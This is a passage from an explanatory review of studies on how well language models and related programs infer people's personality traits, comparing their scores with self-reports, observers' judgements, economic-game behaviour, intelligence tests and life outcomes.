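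*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot asked 33 people 20 open questions, such as how they had handled a recent mistake, and a second model scored the conversations. The table shows the correlations with self-reports, with both training runs in the last column.

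| Trait | Facebook posts, untrained | Guided chats, untrained | Interviews, untrained GPT-5 mini | Interviews, trained GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .20 | .46 | −.03 | −.09, −.14 |
| Conscientiousness | .17 | .42 | .16 | .69, .72 |
| Extraversion | .23 | .58 | −.09 | .39, .17 |
| Agreeableness | .14 | .38 | .07 | .63, .63 |
| Neuroticism | .13 | .44 | −.03 | .42, .40 |
| People tested | 1,214 | 33 | 518 | about 104 |

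No trait is consistently the easiest to infer. Extraversion is the easiest in the chats but the hardest for the untrained model in the interviews. Agreeableness is among the easiest for the trained model, but *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found it one of the two hardest in a similar test. The chat figures are also very uncertain, because with 33 people each has a margin of error of about ±.3.

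### Why the results differ

The amount of text does not explain why untrained models did better on the diaries than on the interviews. The interviews were longer, averaging 2,955 words, compared with about 1,800 for a set of diaries. When the Kent State group varied the transcript length in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, 100 words were too few, but 1,000 words gave higher correlations than the full transcript.

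A more likely reason, and the one Zhu and colleagues give, is the kind of text. The diarists wrote on about 15 different days and chose which event to describe. The interviewees answered set questions in one sitting, often about something frightening or painful. Almost anyone sounds anxious when describing a bad fire. In Funder's terms, the interview is a stronger situation, so differences between people show less.

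The chatbot in the Matšenas study also asked set questions, but the researchers had designed them to bring out the Big Five traits. That may be why its correlations are higher, but it also made the conversation more like a spoken questionnaire.

The BFI-10 may also have lowered the correlations, because it has only two items per trait. Its reliability in this sample ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so a correlation of .42 with a perfectly reliable questionnaire would fall to about .28 for openness and .35 for conscientiousness. GPT-5 mini's correlations were far below that, and the trained model did well on the same ten items, so a poor questionnaire explains only part of the result.

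In the 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues also removed punctuation and common words from the text before giving it to the models. They used a standard list of common words that includes "I", "my" and "not", so "I am not a nervous person" becomes "nervous person". In 2026 they gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, and its best correlation was still only .16, so this preprocessing was not the main problem either.

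The instructions may have mattered more. Ringwald and colleagues told each model to "respond as if you are the participant", and Wright and colleagues also had models answer as each person would. The Kent State group told GPT-5 mini to act as a psychologically insightful agent. Answering as a participant means predicting what she would tick, including answers influenced by vanity, while answering as a psychologist means judging what she is actually like. The first approach has an advantage when the results are compared with her own questionnaire, even if the second describes her more accurately.

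The high figures for trained models may also come partly from identifying which group a person belonged to. The 518 people came from five groups with partly different interview questions, and the firefighters talked about firefighting. If the groups also differed in their average questionnaire scores, a model could do well by giving everyone their group's average score. If a fifth of the variation in conscientiousness lay between groups, this alone would produce a correlation of about .45 (the square root of .20). To produce .71, half of the variation would have to lie between groups, which would be a surprisingly large difference.

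Consistent with this suspicion, Zhu and colleagues found in a side test of the regression method that training on 82 people gave a higher correlation for conscientiousness (.58) than training on all 414 (.48). A method that needs so few examples might be learning something crude, although they attribute the pattern partly to untuned settings. Correlations within each group would help settle this, but their figures are for the pooled sample. They also used a single split between training and test data, so some of the result may be luck.

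All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may infer more from the same text. But a stronger model will not make a two-item scale more reliable or recover information the speaker never mentioned.

### Agreement between models

Agreement between AI profiles is easy to get, though Ruth would probably start to believe she was anxious if three assistants all said so. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini score the same 50 people three times, and its conscientiousness scores reached 1.00 on an agreement index with a maximum of 1. Across the full sample, however, its conscientiousness scores correlated at only .25 with the speakers' own questionnaire scores.

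Marengo and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and averaged the results, which made each model's scores almost perfectly repeatable. After they also averaged over both years of posts, agreement between the two models ranged from .58 for neuroticism to .83 for extraversion. The combined scores correlated with self-reports at .13 to .23, as shown in the table above, and at .18 to .31 even after correction for the questionnaire's unreliability.

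The two models may agree because they detect the same personality-relevant signals, as Marengo and colleagues infer, but shared stereotypes could also produce the agreement, as they may have done among Funder's videotape judges. If both models rate people who post about parties as extraverts, they will agree about all of them, including shy people who post about the one party they attend each year.

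Alternatively, the models may have been right and the self-reports wrong. The questionnaire in this study also had two items per trait, and its reliability for agreeableness was only .32. Errors in either the models' profiles or the self-reports could produce high agreement between models and low agreement with the person.

The overlap between models also limits how much averaging their scores helps. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two models that agree at .83, as Gemini and GPT-4o do for extraversion, raises their correlation with a criterion by less than 5%. Consistent with this, Gemini's extraversion scores correlated with self-reports at .21, GPT-4o's at .22, and the combined scores at .23. Averaging ratings from two friends who agree at only .37 would raise the correlation by 21%. Averaging seven models that agreed at .80 would raise it by about 10%, and adding more models could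 not increase that gain beyond 12%. Wright and colleagues' advice to average across models is sound, but averaging probably accounts for little of the gap between their results and those from the interviews.

### Scores that bunch together

A correlation depends on how people compare with one another, so it can fail to show that a model gives nearly everyone similar scores. In the interview studies, the untrained models gave too many moderate and high scores and too few low ones. The surplus of high scores was largest for agreeableness and conscientiousness, at nearly 300 of 518 people.

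Some measures of accuracy give a high score to a model that rates everyone near the middle. Zhu and colleagues sorted scores into low, moderate and high, and counted how often a model came within one category of the self-report. Meta's LLaMA model did so 100% of the time on three traits, but so would a model that rated everyone "moderate", since moderate is next to both of the other categories. A stricter index, which corrects for chance agreement, was no higher than .11 for any model or trait.

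Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, found a related bias when they asked five models whether a trait was present or absent in a text. Longer prompts that described each trait in detail produced fewer unusable answers, but also made the models more likely to answer "present". The paper also reviews earlier experiments. In one, with 155 Czech participants, GPT-4 often rated people high on a trait and rarely low. In another, GPT-3 tended to give the flattering answer, such as high openness or low neuroticism.

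Models can also score people lower than they score themselves, as happened with the Italian Facebook users on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The models' scores for the interviewees may have looked too high partly because the interviewees had rated themselves modestly on both traits, with averages of 2.63 and 2.74 out of 5.

If a model's ratings bunch at the favorable end, so that it calls almost everyone conscientious, Ruth learns almost nothing from being called conscientious, and her agreement doesn't show that the model inferred her traits accurately.

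### "Does this sound like you?"

Ruth checked her profile by reading it and deciding whether it fitted, a method the psychologist Bertram Forer called "personal validation". This is still a self-report, though it feels different from filling in a questionnaire. In one way it is worse than a questionnaire, because the statement is already there for her to accept.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer describes giving 39 students in his introductory psychology class the same personality sketch. They had filled in a form about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed copy with their name on it. The sketch consisted of 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Before learning that everyone had the same sketch, the students rated how well it captured their personality, from 0 to 5. Only five gave it less than 4, and the average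 was 4.3, according to Dickson and Kelly's review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*. Psychologists now call people's readiness to accept such descriptions the Barnum effect.

The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 of the 13. One statement described "a great need for other people to like and admire you", and 28 of the 39 students accepted it. Another described someone disciplined on the outside but "worrisome and insecure inside", and 35 accepted it. Together they come very close to Ruth's profile (conscientious, anxious, driven by a need for approval). An assistant could have written that profile without reading any of her messages, and most people would have accepted it as a description of themselves.

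Forer's explanation is that nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree. People differ in how much of each trait they have, but a reader who knows only her own case can't tell how she compares. "You sometimes worry" is true of everyone in Ruth's office. A claim that she worries more than nine in ten of her colleagues could be false, so it would be worth checking, but Ruth would have trouble checking it herself.

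Students also extended their acceptance of the sketch to the test behind it. The harshest student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Forer found no significant relation between how many statements students accepted and how highly they rated the test. He concluded that people's overall judgments are more misleading than their judgments of single statements. Anyone who must ask Ruth about the profile should therefore ask about each statement separately.

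Matšenas and colleagues ran a modern version of personal validation. After the chats, their 33 participants completed a 50-item questionnaire, then saw the trait scores from both methods and rated how accurate each was. The average rating was about 4 out of 5 for both methods, with no significant difference. Matšenas and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that users find assessment by conversation acceptable, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because people gave similar ratings to the personality description Forer took from an astrology book.

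The study did not test how participants would rate a false profile. It could have given half of them someone else's scores or a generic set. If they had rated these at 4 as well, the ratings would not have been evidence that the profiles were accurate, whereas clearly lower ratings would have shown that people recognise something specific to themselves. Even that result would show only that the profile fits a person's self-image. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling validation against self-reports "inherently circular".

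### A perfect match with self-report

A model that reproduced everyone's questionnaire answers exactly would be flawless by the usual test, which is agreement with those answers. It would save people from filling in forms, but it would provide no information about them beyond what the forms contain, and it would copy every blind spot. It would predict job performance only as well as workers' own ratings do, and going by the studies that Connelly and Ones pooled, one observant colleague would predict it better.

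Training a model on questionnaire answers rewards it for matching people's self-image, even where that differs from their actual traits. The jump from .16 to .72 for conscientiousness in the interviews might reflect better judgement of character, better guesses about how people describe themselves, or recognition of which group they belonged to. Zhu and colleagues are careful to describe their models' scores as predictions of self-reported traits, not direct measurements of personality.

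Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. If the model rates Ruth's anxiety a 5 and she rates it a 2, either rating could be wrong, or she and the model may be using the scale differently. More questionnaires from Ruth or more profiles from the same messages would not show which explanation is right.

When a model's profile disagrees with a person's questionnaire answers, a third measure can sometimes help show which is more accurate. In the diary study by Ringwald and colleagues, the models and the participants disagreed about the participants' anankastia, a tendency towards rigid perfectionism and excessive self-control. The participants' daily self-ratings of it were unrelated to anything the clinical interviewers had recorded. The models' ratings correlated at .30 with the interviewers' count of anxiety and depression symptoms, which often accompany such rigidity. But the models' ratings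 didn't correlate with the interviewers' own rating of anankastia either, so the evidence favours the models only slightly. In a comparison with self-reports alone, the same disagreement would have counted against them.

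## Model profiles compared with the judgements of human observers

A researcher who distrusts Ruth's questionnaire answers could ask other people to judge her instead. Trained strangers could read the same messages as the model, but they could not tell whether those messages misrepresented her. Paul knows her from elsewhere, so if he agreed with the model, that would be stronger evidence that the model is right, because he would be drawing on different information. Most studies with human observers have used strangers.

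### Programs trained on interviewers' ratings

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) studied software of the kind employers use to screen job applicants. The programs were regressions, not language models, and used people's words, the sound of their voices and their facial movements. In three samples, 1,073 students and online workers recorded mock interviews that averaged three to seven and a half minutes. Most of them also rated their own Big Five traits. Between three and seven psychology students or research assistants then watched each recording and rated the person. The study calls these raters interviewers, although they never spoke to the participants.

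The researchers trained some programs to predict the interviewers' ratings and others to predict the self-ratings, then tested both on people left out of the training. Predictions from the programs trained on interviewers' ratings correlated with those ratings at .41 on average, and predictions from the programs trained on self-ratings correlated with self-ratings at .10. The correlations fell to .37 and .07 when the programs scored people from the other samples, who had answered different questions. Given two of these people, a program trained on interviewers' ratings would put them in the same order as the interviewers did about 62% of the time, and one trained on self-ratings would match the order of their self-ratings about 52% of the time.

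The large gap between how well programs predict interviewers' impressions and how well they predict self-ratings has a fairly simple explanation. The interviewers knew only what was in the recording, so a program could measure whatever shaped their impressions. People rate themselves on a lifetime of experience, of which the recording contains a few minutes. Suppose that a trait correlates at .50 with how people behave in an interview and at .70 with how they rate themselves, and that nothing else links the two. Behaviour and self-rating will then correlate at .50 × .70 = .35, and no program that sees only the behaviour can do better. This limit doesn't apply to interviewers' impressions, which could correlate with the behaviour at .80 even if the behaviour were unrelated to the trait.

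The human ratings fit this explanation. The interviewers' ratings correlated with self-ratings at only about .21 on average, and at .09 for conscientiousness. Unreliable questionnaires can't explain these low correlations, since the self-ratings were more reliable than the interviewers' averaged ratings.

So the programs had learned to reproduce interviewers' impressions, which were not necessarily accurate. Hickman and colleagues compared the programs' scores with students' school and college grades and their results on the SAT and ACT, the two American college admissions tests. The students reported their own grades and test results, but such reports usually correlate above .80 with the real ones. Programs trained on interviewers' ratings weakly predicted some of these outcomes. In one sample, a program's five trait scores together explained 6% of the variation in high-school grades, and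 added two or three percentage points to what self-ratings and interviewers' ratings already explained. They did not predict college grades.

The correlations for conscientiousness are the most interesting. The table shows the correlations for human ratings in each of the two student samples, and the range of correlations across samples for the programs.

| Outcome | Self-ratings | Interviewers' ratings | Programs trained on interviewers |
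|---|---|---|---|
| High-school grades | .22, .25 | .09, .10 | .09 to .21 |
| College grades | .08, .20 | .15, .19 | −.05 to .11 |
| SAT, verbal | −.01, .06 | .17, .19 | .10 to .19 |
| SAT, mathematics | −.02, .00 | .24, .08 | −.05 to .02 |
| ACT | .05, .15 | .17, .23 | .09 to .22 |

Conscientious pupils should get better grades because they do the work, and the self-ratings roughly followed that pattern. The interviewers' ratings were more closely related to verbal test scores than to high-school grades. The programs' scores were related to the verbal test but not at all to mathematics. In all three samples, the programs gave higher conscientiousness scores for long answers and long words, and lower scores for words like "OK" and "yes". Hickman and colleagues consider these cues relevant to the trait. It seems at least as likely that articulate people strike interviewers as conscientious.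 This is only a suspicion, because the differences are small and each figure has a margin of error of roughly .1 or more.

The results are worse for anxiety. Another 99 students recorded the same interview twice, usually a week or two apart, and the researchers compared one program's scores for the first interview with a different program's scores for the second. Each program was trained on interviewers' ratings from a different sample. Agreement between their scores was .66 for extraversion and .53 for conscientiousness, but only .05 for emotional stability, so if one program rated Ruth as anxious, that would barely help predict the other's rating of her.

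Traits are easier to infer when interview questions target them. In *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), 710 people answered eight questions designed to bring out extraversion and conscientiousness. A trained algorithm explained 32% of the differences in observers' ratings of these traits (a correlation of about .57) and 12% of the differences in self-ratings (about .35). Observers' ratings were again easier to predict, but the correlation with self-ratings was far higher than the .10 in the earlier study. The algorithm also did better when it scored a trait from answers to questions about that trait, which fits the idea that most interviews contain too little relevant behaviour.

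Predicting personality from a transcript without the video may sacrifice only a modest amount of accuracy. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected mock interviews from 646 people, with ratings from the participants and from trained observers. Methods that combined words, voice and face predicted personality only modestly better than strong methods that used words alone. One of the six interview questions asks how the participant's best friend would describe them, and the answer is a self-report even though it sounds like an informant report.

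### Real applicants

Stevenor et al. trained programs on what people said in low-stakes mock interviews and on interviewers' ratings of them, then applied the programs to 107 people in interviews with real stakes. These applicants also rated themselves, and were rated by references who knew them from elsewhere. The programs' scores were closest to the interviewers' ratings. This supports using the programs as a cheaper replacement for interviewers, but gives less support for using them to learn what an applicant is like, since the references had much more to go on, though they also had reasons to be kind.

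Stevenor et al. also had supervisors' later ratings of job performance for 25 people. The programs' scores had weak to moderate correlations with these ratings, but none was statistically significant. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, so these results leave open whether the programs are useful for predicting job performance.

The scores for every trait except emotional stability also correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke. Extraverts may well talk more. But if talking more also raises a person's scores for openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, the program is basing several trait scores on the same piece of information.

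### Strangers who read the transcript

*From Tasks to Traits* (2026) tested a system more like the assistant that profiled Ruth than any of these programs. In the study, 363 people held brief online group discussions as part of an assessment centre, a set of exercises in which employers observe how candidates behave. Software transcribed the discussions and separated the speakers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, then inferred each speaker's Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence. Eight trained raters judged 100 of the transcripts, with four raters for each.

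The researchers in this study judged both the model and the human raters against the participants' results on trait tests. The model's correlations with those results were .20 for openness and intelligence, between .12 and .16 for narcissism, extraversion and agreeableness, and between .07 and .11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness. For most traits these were higher than the human raters' correlations, but with 100 transcripts such small differences could easily be due to chance.

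The model's low correlations, .07 to .11, are mostly due to the transcript, since four trained people who read the same words generally did no better. Without that benchmark, the correlations would look like the model's failure, so more studies of language models should include human readers. The comparison also shows that "beating humans" at judging personality can mean very little, because the humans here had read only one short discussion among strangers.

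Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults about how they had behaved in situations at work. Participants typed much less to the chatbot than other people had said to human interviewers. A language model scored the answers about as well as human raters did, but its scores for different traits were closely correlated, as if they all reflected one general impression of the person. Adding the model's scores to self-ratings improved predictions of helpful behaviour at work. However, the participants had reported that behaviour themselves, so the improvement may not hold for behaviour reported by colleagues.

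### The personalities of famous people

The highest agreement between a language model and human observers comes from judgements of public figures. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the average ratings of 600 people. Correlations ranged from .76 for openness to .87 for agreeableness. A single human rater agreed less with the average (.56 to .66) than the model did.

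Cao and Kosinski present this as a measure of public perception, and it should be read only as that. They asked the model how far *most people* would agree that a figure was, for example, extraverted and enthusiastic. Its training text contained many opinions about these people, and the human raters had presumably read many of the same ones. The model placed the Zodiac Killer, an American murderer whom the police never identified, among the ten least extraverted figures, although nobody knows how extraverted he was.

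The wide range of people also makes the task easier. Mother Teresa is easy to rank above Saddam Hussein on agreeableness, and pairs that different raise the correlation. Ruth and Tom are probably much closer together, and no newspaper has described either of them.

### Friends who know the person from elsewhere

The best-known comparison between a computer's judgements and those of people's friends is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, a 2015 study of 86,220 Facebook users by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell. They trained a program to predict questionnaire answers from the pages each user had "liked". Its predictions correlated with users' self-ratings at .56, while ratings by the users' Facebook friends correlated at .49.

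That comparison measured accuracy against self-reports, and the program had learned from other users' self-reports. The friends had no such training and were answering a different question, which was what they thought of the person. Youyou and colleagues also found that the program's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did. These three outcomes were also self-reported, though some others in the study came from Facebook's records of what users did on the site. Political attitudes are especially easy to predict for a program that can see which politicians a user has liked. The study showed that a record of likes can predict how people describe themselves better than a friend can, which is a narrower claim than the one in its title.

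*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* also includes a small comparison with friends' ratings. Facebook friends had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about 68 of the users whose posts GPT-4 had scored. GPT-4's scores correlated with the friends' ratings at .28 on average, about as well as the users' self-ratings did (.30).

For conscientiousness, the model's ratings and the friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' own. The users might have been wrong, since other people are often better judges of this trait. Peters and Matz suggest another possibility, that the model may have copied a human bias. The friends could also read the same posts as the model, so their ratings were not fully independent of its ratings. With 68 people, each correlation could be off by about .2.

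A larger study avoids some of these problems. Oltmanns, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Language-based AI modeling of personality traits and pathology from life narrative interviews*, recorded 1,409 older adults in St. Louis telling their life stories for about 20 minutes. They trained RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model, to predict personality scores from the transcripts. Its predictions reached correlations above .40 with the scores of people who were not in the training data. They were also related to informants' ratings of the same people's personalities. This is stronger support than agreement with someone who heard the interview, because the informants knew the participants from daily life.

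This evidence still doesn't show whether the model or the informant is the better judge. That would take a study that has both judge the same people and checks their judgements against something other than self-report. A search for such a study from 2025 or 2026 found none, so the University of Michigan's suggestion that AI may understand people better than their families do is still untested.

### Agreement about the average person

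A model and an observer can agree about Ruth even if neither knows anything specific to her. Most people come across as fairly agreeable, reasonably conscientious and not very neurotic, so if both describe Ruth that way, they will agree with each other and be roughly right.

The remedy is to subtract the average profile from both the model's profile and the friends' profile, then check whether the remaining differences still match. In the invented example below, scores run from 1 to 5, and the figures in brackets are distances from the average. For simplicity, the model and the friends have the same average.

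| Trait | Average person | Model on Ruth | Friends on Ruth | Friends on Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.5 | 3.4 (−0.1) | 3.6 (+0.1) | 3.6 (+0.1) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.8 | 4.0 (+0.2) | 4.1 (+0.3) | 3.6 (−0.2) |
| Extraversion | 3.2 | 3.0 (−0.2) | 3.0 (−0.2) | 3.4 (+0.2) |
| Agreeableness | 4.2 | 4.0 (−0.2) | 3.9 (−0.3) | 4.3 (+0.1) |
| Neuroticism | 2.3 | 2.6 (+0.3) | 2.4 (+0.1) | 2.1 (−0.2) |

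Across the five traits, the model's raw scores for Ruth correlate at .98 with her friends' scores for her, but they also correlate at .86 with the scores Tom's friends gave Tom. The model's figures in brackets for Ruth correlate at .78 with those from her friends and at −.97 with those Tom's friends gave Tom. In this example, the model has picked up something specific to Ruth. If its figures in brackets had fitted Tom equally well, the .98 would not have been evidence of that.

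Five traits are too few for a reliable comparison of one person's profiles, so a real study would use more traits and repeat the comparison for everyone, to check whether each profile fits its owner better than it fits other people. Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, used 30 narrower traits to compare the self-ratings of 4,115 people with ratings by someone who knew them well. They subtracted the average self-rating for each trait from the self-ratings, and the average informant rating from the informants' ratings. The same precaution matters for models, which may rate everyone too favourably in their own way.

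This problem arises when researchers compare whole profiles or count how often two judges give nearly the same score. It doesn't affect the single-trait correlations reported in the studies above, because a correlation across people already measures each score relative to the average.

### Stereotypes of groups

Subtracting one overall average does not remove the effect of stereotypes about age, sex or occupation, because these raise some people's scores and lower others'. If the model and a human reader both assume that women are kinder than men, they will agree about who is agreeable in any group of men and women.

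Peters and Matz's data show how strong such an assumption can be. Women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness, going by the published test statistics. GPT-4 rated them about 0.9 standard deviations higher. If human observers had the same bias, and neither they nor the model knew anything else about anyone, the observers' ratings would still correlate with the model's at about .16. GPT-4 did not exaggerate every difference between women and men. Women described themselves as clearly more neurotic, but GPT-4's scores showed no significant gap.

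Trained programs can have similar faults. The algorithm in *Beyond traditional interviews* often amplified differences between the sexes in favour of women. Models that see a face may also favour attractive people. PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* describes research in which ChatGPT's judgements of faces generally matched average human opinion, including this preference.

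Allik and colleagues accounted for age and sex in their Czech and Estonian samples by standardising scores separately for men and women, with each sex split at age 30. Ruth's agreeableness would then be measured relative to other women over 30, and a judge who knew only her age and sex would have no basis for estimating it. Peters and Matz similarly corrected for sex, and GPT-4's correlations with self-reports barely changed, so stereotypes about women had not produced them. They reported this check for self-reports but not for the friends' ratings, where a shared stereotype would be a greater concern.

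If women really are more neurotic than men on average, then knowing that someone is a woman is weak evidence about how neurotic she is, and the correction discards that evidence. Hickman and colleagues make a related point about interviewers. They accept that shared stereotypes might explain why the programs worked across samples, but add that some apparent rater error could be accurate, because people with one good quality may tend to have others.

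Stereotypes about the way people talk are harder to correct for. If readers and models both associate long words with conscientiousness, their ratings will agree for people of any sex or age, and none of the subtractions described here will remove that agreement. Adding more readers would only make it look more reliable. To find out whether the ratings are right, someone has to check behaviour, such as whether people who use long words also meet their deadlines.

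## Recorded behaviour, ability tests and life outcomes as checks

A log of Ruth's deadlines would show whether she delivers on time, whatever she, Paul or her manager thinks of her. Intelligence tests have answer keys, and university records show whether a student received a degree. A model cannot do well on checks like these merely by agreeing with someone's opinion of the person.

Vazire and Mehl require such a criterion to be independent of the judgements under test and to represent how the person usually behaves. Laboratory behaviour may not be typical of the person, and people's reports of their own daily lives may not be independent of the judgements. Vazire and Mehl tried to meet both requirements by having students wear a sound recorder for four days. Studies of language models have mostly used criteria that are easier to collect.

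### Choices made for real money

Economic games are a simple way to record behaviour. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. Being generous in this game costs the player money, unlike claiming to be generous on a questionnaire.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used five such games to test how well a model can simulate a particular person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and played the games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received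 information about each person, excluding the answers it had to predict, and answered in that person's place.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Big Five, correlation | Games, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – | .39 |
| The sample's most common answer, or its average | 59.3% | – | .28 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | .73 | .27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | .83 | .28 |
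| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | .86 | .29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | .95 | .21 |

Every choice in the games column is on a scale from 0 to 1. If a player gives away half the money (.50) and the model predicts a fifth (.20), the error is .30.

Knowing more about a person helped the model predict survey answers but not choices in the games. Even with a two-hour interview about someone's life, its predictions of their choices were about as accurate as assuming that everyone was average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, this is an old problem with self-report, which both the interviews and the surveys relied on.

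The model also chose options closer to those that would earn the most money than people did, which Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. This is a mistake about people in general, and giving the model more facts about one person did not correct it. Training a smaller model on other participants' choices reduced the error to .24, but that model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

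Some of the error comes from the games themselves, because participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by .21 on average. But predicting their second choices from their first was still more accurate than assuming that everyone is average, which gave an error of .28, so participants differed in consistent ways that the model failed to predict. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, which makes the unfavourable result more believable.

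Park and colleagues propose giving models observed behaviour as well as self-reports. They cite research in which a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use accurately predicted that person's later behaviour. Phone and computer logs are also attractive as checks because they build up over weeks without any effort from the person. But a log records acts without the reasons for them. Ruth's log might show eleven calls to her landlord in May, which could be mistaken for a sign of sociability or anxiety when she was calling about a broken boiler.

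### Scoring against a person's own consistency

A model shouldn't be expected to match all of a person's survey answers, because people change some of their answers when asked again. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks. The model matched 72.8% of their answers, which is 92% of the participants' own rate. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, calculated the same way but using the interviews alone.

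These ratios sound better than they are. Giving everyone the most common answer requires no knowledge of any individual, yet it matches 59.3% of answers, which is already 75% of the participants' own consistency. A fairer scale would start there:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = .67

On this scale, the interviews and surveys moved the model two thirds of the way from having no information about the individual to matching the person's own consistency, while demographics moved it about 5% of the way.

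A person's consistency is not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Suppose Ruth answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (.8² + .2²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Its accuracy would be 118% of her consistency, even though it can't detect her mood.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person using detailed information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, and compared each person's responses with their twin's.

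On average, the twins' responses correlated with the people's at .20, which means the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. Twins given only demographic data reached about .15. On another measure, where 1 means no error, the full twins scored .748, but demographic twins scored .746 and random answers .629. Changing the underlying model or its settings raised the average correlation to .23 at best.

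The gap between this .20 and the .86 that Park and colleagues report for the Big Five comes partly from how the two figures were calculated. Park and colleagues checked, for each person, whether the model got the pattern of that person's traits right. Giving everyone the average profile works well in any comparison of whole profiles, which is presumably how the model reached .73 from demographics alone. Peng and colleagues correlated the answers to each question across people, which shows whether the twins capture differences between people such as Ruth and Tom. The tasks differed too, since many of the new studies asked about things far removed from the original 500 questions.

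Most of these outcomes were still things people said, such as how willing they were to share an article or how likely they were to apply for a job. Some studies also use "behaviour" to mean self-reported behaviour. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) had models simulate 357 people and predict their conduct at work, then checked the predictions against the people's own answers to questions such as how often they had wasted their employer's supplies. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) follows the usual design of treating people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire as the gold standard. A digital twin can do well on such tests by imitating how a person answers questionnaires.

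### Tests with right answers

Intelligence is the cleanest case for checking a profile, because Ruth's test score doesn't depend on what she or her friends think of her. Schooling, tiredness and lack of effort can still distort the score.

For *In the Blink of an AI*, Härtel had Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4, rate the intelligence, narcissism and Big Five traits of 406 people from their LinkedIn profiles. Copilot's intelligence ratings correlated at .24 with tested intelligence, so it would put two people in the right order about 58% of the time. The correlation was .20 for openness and extraversion, and Copilot did no better than chance on less visible traits.

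The .24 is better evidence than the .20, although the numbers are close. An earlier study by Härtel, Schuler and Back, *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen, who is the greatest and smartest ever*, also looked for signs of narcissism and intelligence in LinkedIn profiles. According to the summary *Can LinkedIn Profiles help recruiters assess personality traits such as Narcissism?* (2024), that study also covered 406 users, and it measured intelligence with aptitude tests but narcissism with self-reports. The Copilot study probably used the same people and measures. If so, it checked the intelligence ratings against a test with right answers, but the trait ratings against people's opinions of themselves.

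Härtel also had Copilot rate every profile twice. The two sets of ratings correlated at up to .81 for observable traits but as low as .31 for less visible ones. A rating with a reliability of .31 can't correlate above .56 with anything else, and Copilot might well describe someone as anxious on one reading and calm on the next, from the same profile. Averaging ten readings would raise the reliability to about .82 by the Spearman-Brown formula, but it would also make any misreading of the profile more consistent.

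Copilot may not have needed much psychological insight to rate intelligence. A LinkedIn profile lists degrees and employers, and universities and employers select people partly on ability. The profile contains no comparable evidence of anxiety, so a model's success in rating intelligence is weak evidence that it can judge other characteristics.

Psychologists can't simply write an equivalent test for anxiety or conscientiousness either. A question like "Do you get nervous easily?" has no answer key. Ability tests also measure what people can do when they try, whereas a trait is what they tend to do. A timed planning exercise could show that Ruth can organise a project, but many people with that ability still leave projects until the night before.

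### Grades, health and work

Life outcomes are closer to what people want a profile for. Fan and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Can an AI Chatbot Infer Personality?*, had students chat with a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and complete a long Big Five questionnaire. They trained a program to predict the questionnaire scores from the chats, then compared the predicted scores with the students' grades and with peers' ratings of how well the students had adjusted to college. The peer ratings are opinions, but they don't come from the students being assessed.

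To test incremental validity, researchers first predict an outcome from self-reports alone, then add the program's scores and see whether the prediction improves. K-State Today's *K-State collaborative psychology research finds AI chatbot can infer someone's personality* (2023) reports that predictions improved in some analyses, such as those that used extraversion to predict grades and adjustment. According to Sylvara and colleagues, the program's scores also helped predict academic performance beyond what ACT scores predicted.

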